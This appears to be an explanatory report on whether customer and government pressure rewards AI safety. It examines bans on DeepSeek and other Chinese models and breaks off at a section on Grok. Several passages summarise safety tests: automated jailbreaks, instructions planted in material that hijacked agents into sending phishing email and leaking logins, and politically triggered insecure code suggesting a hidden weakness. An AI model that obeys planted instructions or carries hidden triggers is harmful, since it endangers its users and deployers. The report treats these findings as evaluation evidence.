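# Customer, procurement and government pressure on AI developers with weak safety records

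## How pressure from buyers could reach an AI developer

Market discipline is pressure on a firm's conduct from those who can refuse to buy, carry, fund or insure its products. AI developers face it from governments, companies that use their models, app stores and cloud platforms that carry them, and insurers. Some leading developers believe that working hard on safety wins them customers. If they are right, those customers should also be leaving developers that do less on safety. It is an open question whether they are, and much of the pressure on developers has other causes, such as their country of origin.

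Safety here means preventing a model from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or pursuing goals that nobody intended. A developer's safety record is what outsiders know about its testing, safeguards, disclosures and incidents.

The question matters most for challengers, the developers trying to catch up with the market leaders or take their customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people raced each other and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe moves. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result fits the common worry that a firm that is behind will cut back on testing.

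DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, released a cheap model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and has since merged into his rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, is a market leader rather than a challenger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking the risks seriously.

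DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish many of their models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run the model on their own computers. The deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its work or builds it into a product, may therefore have no dealings with the developer. A hospital can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without paying DeepSeek or sending it any data. If the hospital then decides the model is unsafe and deletes it, DeepSeek loses a user but no income. DeepSeek also cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, or stop someone from training the safeguards out of them.

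### The race to the top

The plainest claim that safety pays is in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page that sets out the company's values. Anthropic calls building reliable and secure systems a collective responsibility and adds, "and the market agrees". It wants a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Amodei argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes in the market can start such a race. Fortune (2025) reports that he describes the opposite as a race to the bottom, in which companies rush out products without regard for the risks.

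"Pressure from buyers" can refer to two mechanisms, which require different evidence. In the first, buyers prefer safer models, so careless developers lose sales until they improve. In the second, one developer publishes a safety policy and its rivals write similar ones, whether or not any customer asked.

Most of Anthropic's own evidence is about imitation. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that calls for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Reviewing the policy two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had built comparable filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It also said such policies had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. The review doesn't describe any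 rival losing a sale. The timing also doesn't prove that rivals were following Anthropic, because companies that expected the same laws had their own reasons to write similar documents. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, divides the company's founding thesis into two claims. The first is that safety-minded labs must stay at the frontier because powerful AI is coming anyway, and the second is that competition on safety will lead rivals to raise their standards. He thinks the first claim is holding up well and the second is in trouble.

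The usual evidence for pressure from customers is Anthropic's success in selling to businesses. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic receives 40% of what companies spend on large language models and OpenAI receives 27%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic had 12%. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. Some buyers also cite safety. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told VentureBeat that Anthropic gave safety and security a higher priority than other developers did.

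The VentureBeat article mostly describes predictability. Claude behaves much the same from one version to the next, so a firm with thousands of employees does not have to rewrite its instructions after every release. The article argues that the same testing makes a model both predictable and safe, which may be true. But a model could summarise contracts consistently and still be willing to help a stranger plan an attack, and the customer would notice only the consistency in everyday use.

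### Why the market might not reward safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies to AI economists' standard account of when markets reward product safety. If a company and its consumers know how safe its product is, and consumers prefer safer products and act on that preference, they will avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it. An unsafe product will also expose the company to reputational damage, lawsuits and action by regulators. The paper, whose three authors were all then at OpenAI, concluded that these incentives are weaker for AI companies than for companies in other industries.

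Buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions. Buyers could wait for failures and judge by those, but Askell and colleagues point out that this is a poor method when one failure may be irreversible. Developers also have difficulty assessing their own models, and a procurement officer with a questionnaire is unlikely to do better. Anthropic admitted in its review that some models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds, but that it could not say whether they had crossed them because the science of evaluation was not good enough.

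A faulty brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car, so the driver's caution covers only part of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, where the victims are not the customers. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their incentive to prevent catastrophes is also weaker, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. Much of what companies disclose about risk also goes to people with money at stake. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, though a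 prospectus is partly meant to inform investors of the risks to them.

Price also works against safety, because a buyer who considers two models equally capable and cannot compare their safety will choose the cheaper one. VentureBeat observes that DeepSeek and Llama, Meta's open-weight family, compete on cost and on the control customers get by running the models themselves. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes a pessimistic case for the American labs, in which open models, mostly Chinese, copy whatever the labs release until free alternatives become "good enough" for most work.

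Safeguards can even make a product less attractive to customers, who notice when a filter interrupts them but don't see the attacks it prevents. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. If Anthropic achieved that by making its filters more accurate, the change made nobody less safe.

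These problems are worse when developers race. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also profit from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they avoid this pattern because regulation, liability and market forces already penalize them for failures. Their argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they concede may not hold, since latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

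Anthropic's history suggests that caution can put a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Fortune (2025) reported that he later said on a podcast that the company's safety work made its commercial pressures even harder to bear. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". But the same article also reports that Claude rose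 to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over how the military could use it. So consumers can reward a developer for restraint, at least when it is front-page news, which test results seldom are.

### Four links from the buyer to the developer

For a buyer's displeasure to change what a developer does about safety, four things have to hold.

- The buyer can observe the safety record, or can rely on someone who has.
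- The buyer cares about it enough to act. Harm to strangers may not qualify.
- The buyer has an alternative. A firm that has built its software around one model faces months of work to leave, and a firm that needs the cheapest model may find that every candidate has a weak record.
- The buyer matters to the developer's revenue. A city council that stops paying for forty accounts has made a statement, and the developer may never hear of it.

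If any of these is missing, the pressure does not reach the developer. Developers can often improve, however. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

Buyers refuse AI products for several reasons that are easily mistaken for concern about safety. Security is about whether an attacker can break into a system or steal from it, and privacy is about who can read what users type. National origin is the country a developer belongs to and the government it answers to, and political neutrality is whether a model's answers favour a side. People differ on where security ends and safety begins. Askell and colleagues treat misuse as a security problem, though they note that some people count it under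 safety, and Anthropic's scaling policy is largely about misuse.

Buyers' concerns about privacy and safety can conflict. According to Stratechery, when Anthropic released its Fable model, it began keeping all users' data for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had promised that it would keep none. Anthropic said this was for safety, because the records help it catch people trying to get around the safeguards. A customer who left over that decision would have been punishing a safety measure for privacy reasons. So a lost customer is weak evidence of anything unless the reason is known. Several governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices, and the US government has bought Grok, but these decisions alone don't show what the governments thought about safety.

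### What a developer gains by becoming safer

A little arithmetic makes the four links easier to compare. Take a developer with a weak safety record that is deciding whether to improve it. The profit it would keep each year by doing so is roughly:

Yearly gain from becoming safer = R × s × m × (p_weak − p_safe)

R is the developer's yearly revenue, s is the share of it that comes from buyers applying pressure, and m is the profit margin. The two probabilities are the chances of losing those buyers with a weak record and with a good one. R, s and m reflect the buyers' importance to the developer. The other three links affect the difference between the probabilities, which shrinks towards zero if the buyers cannot observe the record, do not care about it or have nowhere else to go.

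In an invented example, a developer has revenue of $1 billion a year at a 50% profit margin, and 20% of that revenue comes from buyers who care about safety. That puts $100 million of annual profit at stake. If a good safety record cuts the chance of losing these buyers from 0.6 to 0.1, it raises expected profit by $50 million a year. Keeping these buyers justifies a safety programme only if it costs less than that. The cases below, also invented, keep the same revenue and margin but change the other numbers.

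| Invented case | s | p_weak | p_safe | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers respond to the safety record | 20% | 0.6 | 0.1 | $50 million |
| They respond, but supply little revenue | 1% | 0.6 | 0.1 | $2.5 million |
| Buyers cannot tell a good record from a weak one | 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Buyers ban every developer from the country | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyers object to the developer's safeguards | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 | −$20 million |

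The country ban costs the developer by far the most, $400 million in lost profit, but gives it no incentive to become safer. The developer loses those buyers however safe it becomes, so it would gain nothing from improving safety even if the ban covered all its customers. Its sensible response is to sell elsewhere, perhaps to less careful buyers.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a real example of the negative figure. The government turned against the company after it refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying its products or not buy them at all.

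The formula is crude and can understate the gain, because it leaves out new customers whom a better record might attract and buyers who copy a large buyer's decision. It also assumes that the developer wants profit this year, but a challenger with patient investors may care more about growth. For an open-weight developer, R can be small relative to the number of people using its models, so buyers who disapprove have little money to withhold.

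Large customers can bargain with a developer as well as stay or leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers for it, and in the basic version of the model the developer bears none of that cost directly. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, and each agency then bargains over the fee it will pay. After that, the agencies add training of their own and compete for customers. A safer chatbot saves the agencies money, and the developer can recover some of the saving through a higher fee, while the agencies keep the rest.

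The developer may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, even though every customer wants a safer model. The agencies, which are trying to outdo one another, generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy analyses only everyday failures, not catastrophic risks, where customers bear a smaller part of the harm and the shortfall in safety spending is probably larger.

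### Two tests for any measure

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a ban gives a developer a reason to become safer. That depends on whether the ban would also apply to an equally unsafe developer from another country, and whether the developer could get it lifted by improving its safety.

Each question is a controlled comparison. The country test holds the safety record fixed and changes the developer's nationality. If the measure disappears, there was a reason for it other than safety. The remedy test holds nationality fixed and improves the record, to see whether p_safe is lower than p_weak. An origin-based measure fails both tests, because a developer's country or ownership triggers it and safer conduct cannot lift it. A conduct-based measure is triggered by something the developer or its model does, so a change in conduct can lift it.

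A conduct-based measure may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a government will buy only from developers that store citizens' data inside its borders. The rule applies to every country's developers, and any of them can satisfy it by moving some servers, which leaves the model as dangerous as before. It fails the remedy test because developers can comply without becoming safer. A rule that agencies may buy only models that have passed an independent test for help with biological weapons would be conduct-based and would also pass the remedy test.

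Some measures pass only one of the two tests. A permanent blacklist for any developer that causes a grave accident passes the country test but fails the remedy test. It may frighten other developers into taking care, but a blacklisted developer gains nothing by improving. A safety examination that a government demands only of Chinese developers passes the remedy test, because it gives them a real reason to improve, but it fails the country test, because equally careless domestic developers can keep selling without being examined.

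Buyers often give several reasons for a measure. A ban that cites data storage, espionage and unsafe answers passes the remedy test only if safer answers alone would end it. The buyer's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether they would. Better evidence is whether the buyer readmits a supplier that has fixed the fault, and whether it keeps buying from a domestic supplier with the same fault.

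## Government bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's free-app chart on 27 January 2025, and Texas banned it from state devices four days later. Other states, several national governments and some US federal agencies followed. The early bans kept the app off officials' phones and computers, while an order the US government made public in October 2026 also covers software that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models. Most of the official reasons concern data and espionage, though some officials have also pointed to the models' weak safeguards. None of the bans described here specifies a safety standard that DeepSeek could meet to get the ban lifted.

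A government can ban DeepSeek's phone app, its website, the models themselves, or other companies' products that contain them. The app and the website send whatever a user types to DeepSeek's servers in China. An agency that runs a model on its own computers has much less reason to fear that its data will reach Beijing.

### Device bans in American states and abroad

According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott added six apps to the state's list of prohibited technologies to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of the state's infrastructure. The six are DeepSeek, the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. The ban applies to state employees and contractors, on state devices and on personal devices they use for work. The announcement does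 not discuss how DeepSeek's chatbot behaves.

On the same day, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies, state schools and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because their data would cross the border and might leak. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. The Australian government said it was acting on an unacceptable security risk, not the app's Chinese origin. Later that month it issued a similar direction against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, so it was not singling out China, though both companies answer to governments that Australia distrusts. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers that month because of its data collection and possible leaks (Yonhap, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian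 agencies*, 2026).

The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration in July 2025, after the national cyber security agency warned that Chinese law obliges the company to cooperate with the Chinese state. The agency exempted DeepSeek's open-weight models if an organisation runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. Few other governments distinguished as clearly between DeepSeek's own services and locally run copies of its models.

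In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul barred downloads of DeepSeek on state-managed devices and networks. NY1's *Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI on government devices, networks* (2025) lists the reasons as links to foreign government surveillance and censorship, the harvesting of user data and the theft of technology secrets. The ban did not formally bind the State University of New York (SUNY), but in a memo to its campuses, SUNY chose to follow it for non-research uses, which left researchers free to study the models.

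Virginia followed on 11 February 2025 and gave more detailed reasons. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) forbids agency staff to use any DeepSeek application on government devices, contractors to use one on state equipment, and anyone to use one over the state's wireless networks. It makes an exception for certified public safety purposes. Anyone who already had the app had one day to delete it.

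Governor Glenn Youngkin cited four findings by outside researchers:

- The app contained code that could send users' login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US has barred from operating there.
- The iPhone version switched off a protection that makes apps encrypt what they send.
- Wiz, a cloud security company, had found an exposed DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories.
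- Cisco, the network equipment company, had tested the model with harmful prompts and it had blocked none of them.

Only Cisco's finding is about safety rather than security or privacy. Youngkin's order sets no condition for ending the ban, which lasts until a governor amends or rescinds the order.

Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills in two other states, Georgia and Kansas, that would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. Such a bill would apply to Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen regardless of their test results.

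### Federal agencies and Congress

The US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek in January 2025, and news reports often list this first among federal bans. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the Navy later said it was applying an existing restriction on using publicly available AI tools for official work, which also covered ChatGPT.

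According to Engadget's *Commerce Department divisions reportedly ban DeepSeek from government devices*, a Commerce Department bureau told staff not to download, view or access any DeepSeek app or website on government equipment. Members of Congress were also urging governors to do the same. In a letter of 3 March 2025, they warned that users were unknowingly giving the Chinese Communist Party contracts, documents and financial records, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Twenty-one state attorneys general asked Congress for legislation.

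Section 6604 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, deals with DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which handle classified and other sensitive work. It does not cover most of the civilian government. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a Senate proposal to close that gap. The bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm that owns DeepSeek, or from another company that High-Flyer owns. Because this definition depends on ownership rather than safety, it would still cover a much safer replacement from High-Flyer, but if an American company bought DeepSeek, it might not cover the buyer's new models, even if they were dangerous.

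### The order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies

The executive branch closed most of the gap itself, using a law that grew out of a dispute over Russian software. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products. The following year Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which created a general procedure for removing suppliers that endanger federal systems.

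The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee, begins the procedure by assessing a supplier against a list of factors, which it can add to, and consulting the intelligence agencies about the threat. According to the National Law Review, if the council recommends action, it must supply the information and analysis behind its view. The recommendation then goes to the official responsible for the systems concerned. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems.

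An exclusion order bars agencies from buying a named supplier's products, and a removal order requires them to take out those they already have. Contractors must also obey these orders. OPM, the government's personnel office, lists the duty to obey them in its purchasing rules, alongside the federal bans on TikTok and on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

The government appears to have used the Act publicly only once before it named DeepSeek, judging by Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) and the numbering of the later order. The earlier order, from the Director of National Intelligence, excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss backup software company, from intelligence contracts. It has no end date and had been in force for two months when the government published it. A federal appeals court has also read the Act broadly in a case about the Pentagon's removal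 of Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The government can therefore use the Act against suppliers that are not from hostile countries.

The DeepSeek order, dated 24 July 2026, was also not public at first. The government released the notice on 19 October, and Reuters reported it that day in *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it the next day. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, likewise describes it as a July order that DHS had only just disclosed.

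The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 after reviewing the council's recommendation. The order binds civilian agencies but does not cover their national security systems or the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. The exclusion took effect immediately and extends to lists of approved products and online marketplaces where agencies shop. Agencies must also immediately remove products made by DeepSeek or its affiliates, and third-party products built on "DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

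An agency has 60 days from the issue of the order to request an exception. It must offer a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission or to the national interest, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order, but Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count them. The exception is for agencies, so DeepSeek cannot use it to show that it has improved.

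DHS gave these reasons:

- DeepSeek is a Chinese company with servers in China, where the law gives the state's intelligence and cyber services wide access to private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and the company may also track users by the characteristics of their devices.
- Employees or contractors might type sensitive material into the chatbot, and Beijing could combine it with public data to learn about American citizens or government programmes.
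- Researchers had found several critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.
- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor their network traffic, keep more records, control data exports and flag unusual activity. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

### Finding a model inside bought software

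An agency can block a website quickly, but finding out which model runs inside a product it bought from another company is much harder. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) identifies third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

An agency that buys software to sort letters from the public may not know which language model the software uses. The seller may rent the model from another company, and that company may choose between several models for each request, sending simple letters to the cheapest. The agency sees only the sorted letters, so it may not notice if the model later changes. Asking the software which model it uses is unreliable because models often misidentify themselves. An early DeepSeek model, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

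The network monitoring that DHS recommends would catch software that contacts DeepSeek's servers in China, but not a copy of a DeepSeek model running in an American data centre, which has no reason to contact China. To find those copies, an agency has to rely on what its suppliers disclose, and they have to rely on what their own suppliers disclose.

Open weights also make it unclear what counts as a DeepSeek product. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 to remove its political censorship and released the result under a new name. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from R1. Another company could do the same without DeepSeek's help, and its model would contain none of DeepSeek's parameters. According to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), the order covers any technology built with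 the aid of DeepSeek's models and binds both prime contractors and subcontractors. Read broadly, it might cover ordinary software whose programmer used a DeepSeek model to write some of the code.

A supplier that sells to both government and private customers could keep two versions of its product, one with DeepSeek and one without, but many will probably find it cheaper to drop DeepSeek. The order could therefore influence purchases far outside the government, though DeepSeek would lose no income from suppliers that had been running free copies.

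### What governments had measured

The Cisco test that Virginia cited used only 50 prompts, chosen at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers applied an automated jailbreaking method, which searches for wording that gets past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the prompts. In the same comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed on 96%, or two fewer prompts than R1, and OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%.

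The US government published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first bans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured capability. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so its findings apply to anyone who runs the models privately, without sending data to China.

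In one set of tests, CAISI simulated agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. This is a safety problem as well as a security weakness, because the model itself does the damage.

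In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American reference models with 8%. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. This last result concerns political neutrality, which is separate from refusing harmful requests, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

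The gap between 94% and 8% is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were worse than those of the American models CAISI chose, but it doesn't show that they were worse than every American model's. CAISI compared DeepSeek with models from only two American developers and left out xAI's Grok. Cisco's result for Llama suggests that a wider comparison would have found poor safeguards in other American models too.

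The bans of early 2025 came before the government's CAISI results, which showed a large difference in safety. DHS issued the government's widest ban almost ten months later and could have used those results, but it justified the ban mainly on other grounds. The sources in the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. Among the risks that Bot Mutiny and Woollacott quote from the order, the closest to a safety finding is the warning about malware and vulnerabilities in the models. Neither account mentions harmful requests or hijacked agents.

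The order gives DeepSeek less incentive to make its models safer than a rule with a measurable threshold would have. If a rule had barred models that complied with more than, say, 10% of CAISI's malicious requests, the company could have retrained its model and asked for another test.

### Alibaba and the list of Chinese military companies

Alibaba came under pressure through Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the US. These include firms that belong to the Chinese military and firms that contribute to China's defence industry through the country's policy of joining civilian and military technology.

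The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the list is not itself a ban, but other laws attach consequences to it. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with listed companies for goods or services, with some exceptions. From 30 June 2027, the prohibition will also cover goods and services that include something a listed company produced or developed. The second date could matter more for Alibaba. The Pentagon is unlikely to buy an Alibaba subscription, but an American supplier might well have built a product on Qwen, and it would then face the same tracing problem that DHS has created for DeepSeek.

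On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon briefly posted an updated list of Chinese military companies that added several prominent firms. Later that year it formally listed Alibaba, which asked a court to suspend the designation. While the court considers the request, Pentagon contracting officers must not treat Alibaba as a military company under one contracting statute, but must do so for all other purposes.

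Alibaba's court case depends on its relationship with the Chinese military, and how reliably Qwen refuses dangerous requests has no bearing on it. Alibaba may be able to get off the Pentagon's list by ending any ties the Pentagon objects to, or by proving that they never existed. In that limited sense, the listing depends on the company's conduct. But the law applies only to Chinese companies, so an American developer can sell to its own country's armed forces without risking being listed.

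### Would a safer model get the bans lifted?

Governments have given many reasons for banning DeepSeek and other Chinese models, so it helps to apply the country test and the remedy test to each reason separately. The table describes each reason as if it were the only one.

| Stated reason | Would it apply to an American developer? | Could the developer remove the problem? | Would that make the model safer? |
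|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law gives the state access to company data | No | Only by leaving Beijing's reach | No |
| User data goes to servers in China | A similar worry about data has applied | Yes, by storing it elsewhere | No |
| The phone app has security flaws | In principle | Yes, with an update | No, only the app |
| The model may contain hidden malware | In principle | Partly, though nobody can prove there is none | Yes |
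| The model fails to refuse harmful requests | In principle, but Llama's similar result led to no similar ban | Yes, by retraining it | Yes |
| The model repeats Chinese propaganda | A different rule on neutrality might | Yes, by retraining it | No |
| The company has ties to the Chinese military | No | Perhaps, by cutting them | No |

Only the reasons about malware and harmful requests pass the remedy test, and they played little part in the bans. Even if DeepSeek had raised its score on Cisco's test from zero to perfect, Youngkin could still have cited the possible link to China Mobile and the unencrypted app in Virginia's order. Fixing faults did not help much either. DeepSeek closed the exposed database soon after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings in January, but Youngkin still cited the database in February. A past leak is fair evidence of carelessness, but a company that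 has already fixed the fault has no further repair to offer a regulator.

Microsoft's experience with the House of Representatives was different. The House banned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services it had not approved. In September 2025 it announced that it would introduce Copilot with additional legal and data protections. TechSpot mentions the episode as a sign that American companies have faced restrictions too. The House stated its objection and readmitted Microsoft after the company dealt with it, so the ban was based on conduct, though the conduct concerned data and not safety.

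The comparison is imperfect because the House and DHS are different buyers, and an American institution can rely more on a promise from Microsoft than on one from DeepSeek. Congress can sue Microsoft in an American court, question its executives and inspect its data centres. Even if DeepSeek offered the same terms, it could not promise to disobey the Chinese government.

The federal government has also accused DeepSeek of misconduct that a developer from any country could commit. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in an advisory that DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called this malicious distillation, meaning that the companies used the text to train their own models. A developer can stop doing this, but Bot Mutiny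 notes that the DHS order does not cite the advisory, so stopping would not obviously end the ban.

DeepSeek would probably lose these buyers whatever its safety record, so the bans give it almost no extra reason to improve its safeguards. They probably also cost it little revenue, since government offices were never likely to provide much. The 2018 Act lets a named company contest a recommendation, and officials must review existing orders every year. DeepSeek could use those procedures to argue that its app no longer has the flaws DHS described, but it would still have to answer the objection about Chinese law.

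### Is Chinese law a risk in itself?

Defenders of the bans can reply that it is reasonable to base them on a developer's country rather than its safety record. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a government that wants to keep its documents from Beijing has to consider where a supplier is based. Better refusals of harmful requests, more testing or a published safety policy would not change what Chinese officials can demand. On this view, the risk comes from the developer's origin, so safer conduct should not be enough to lift a ban.

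That argument is strong for the app and the website, which send what users type to a company that cannot lawfully refuse its government. No setting in the model prevents this. The US government can decide to avoid the risk without proving that Beijing has already read anyone's prompts. A European government could make a similar argument about American companies, which must also answer lawful demands from their own government.

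When an agency downloads a model's weights, its data can stay on its own computers, so the case for a ban has to rest on the possibility that someone built a hidden weakness into the model. Testing cannot rule this out, because a tester may never try the input that triggers it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line could have caused it by accident, but the flawed code could harm an agency either way.

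Investigators can still look for a hidden weakness, and a developer can make their work easier by disclosing how it trained the model. A government worried about such weaknesses could demand access and testing from every open-weight developer. DHS instead treated the possibility of a hidden weakness as another reason to exclude a particular company.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the order on 20 October, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of politicising trade and technology. She said that China would protect its companies' legitimate rights. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in making this complaint, which does not address its own power over DeepSeek's data. However, other American measures lend the complaint some support. Reuters places the order alongside a series of actions by the Federal Communications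 Commission, which stopped imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers and planned a vote on barring Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. Drones and chatbots pose different dangers, and the main connection between them here is that they come from China.

National security can justify some of these restrictions, but it poorly explains the full extent of others. The Czech exception fits the danger more closely, because it stops officials from sending data to DeepSeek but lets them run a model that cannot send data anywhere. The American order removes both the service and the locally run model, and leaves each agency to argue for its own exception.

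## Federal safety testing and the purchase of Grok

The treatment of DeepSeek does not show how the US government responds when an American developer's model behaves badly. The closest case is Grok, made by the American company xAI. The chatbot failed in public, and several federal offices examined the model and objected to it. The government bought Grok anyway, although its central purchasing agency delayed one deal by more than two months and kept the model off its own testing platform for at least half a year.

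### The July 2025 posts and two contracts

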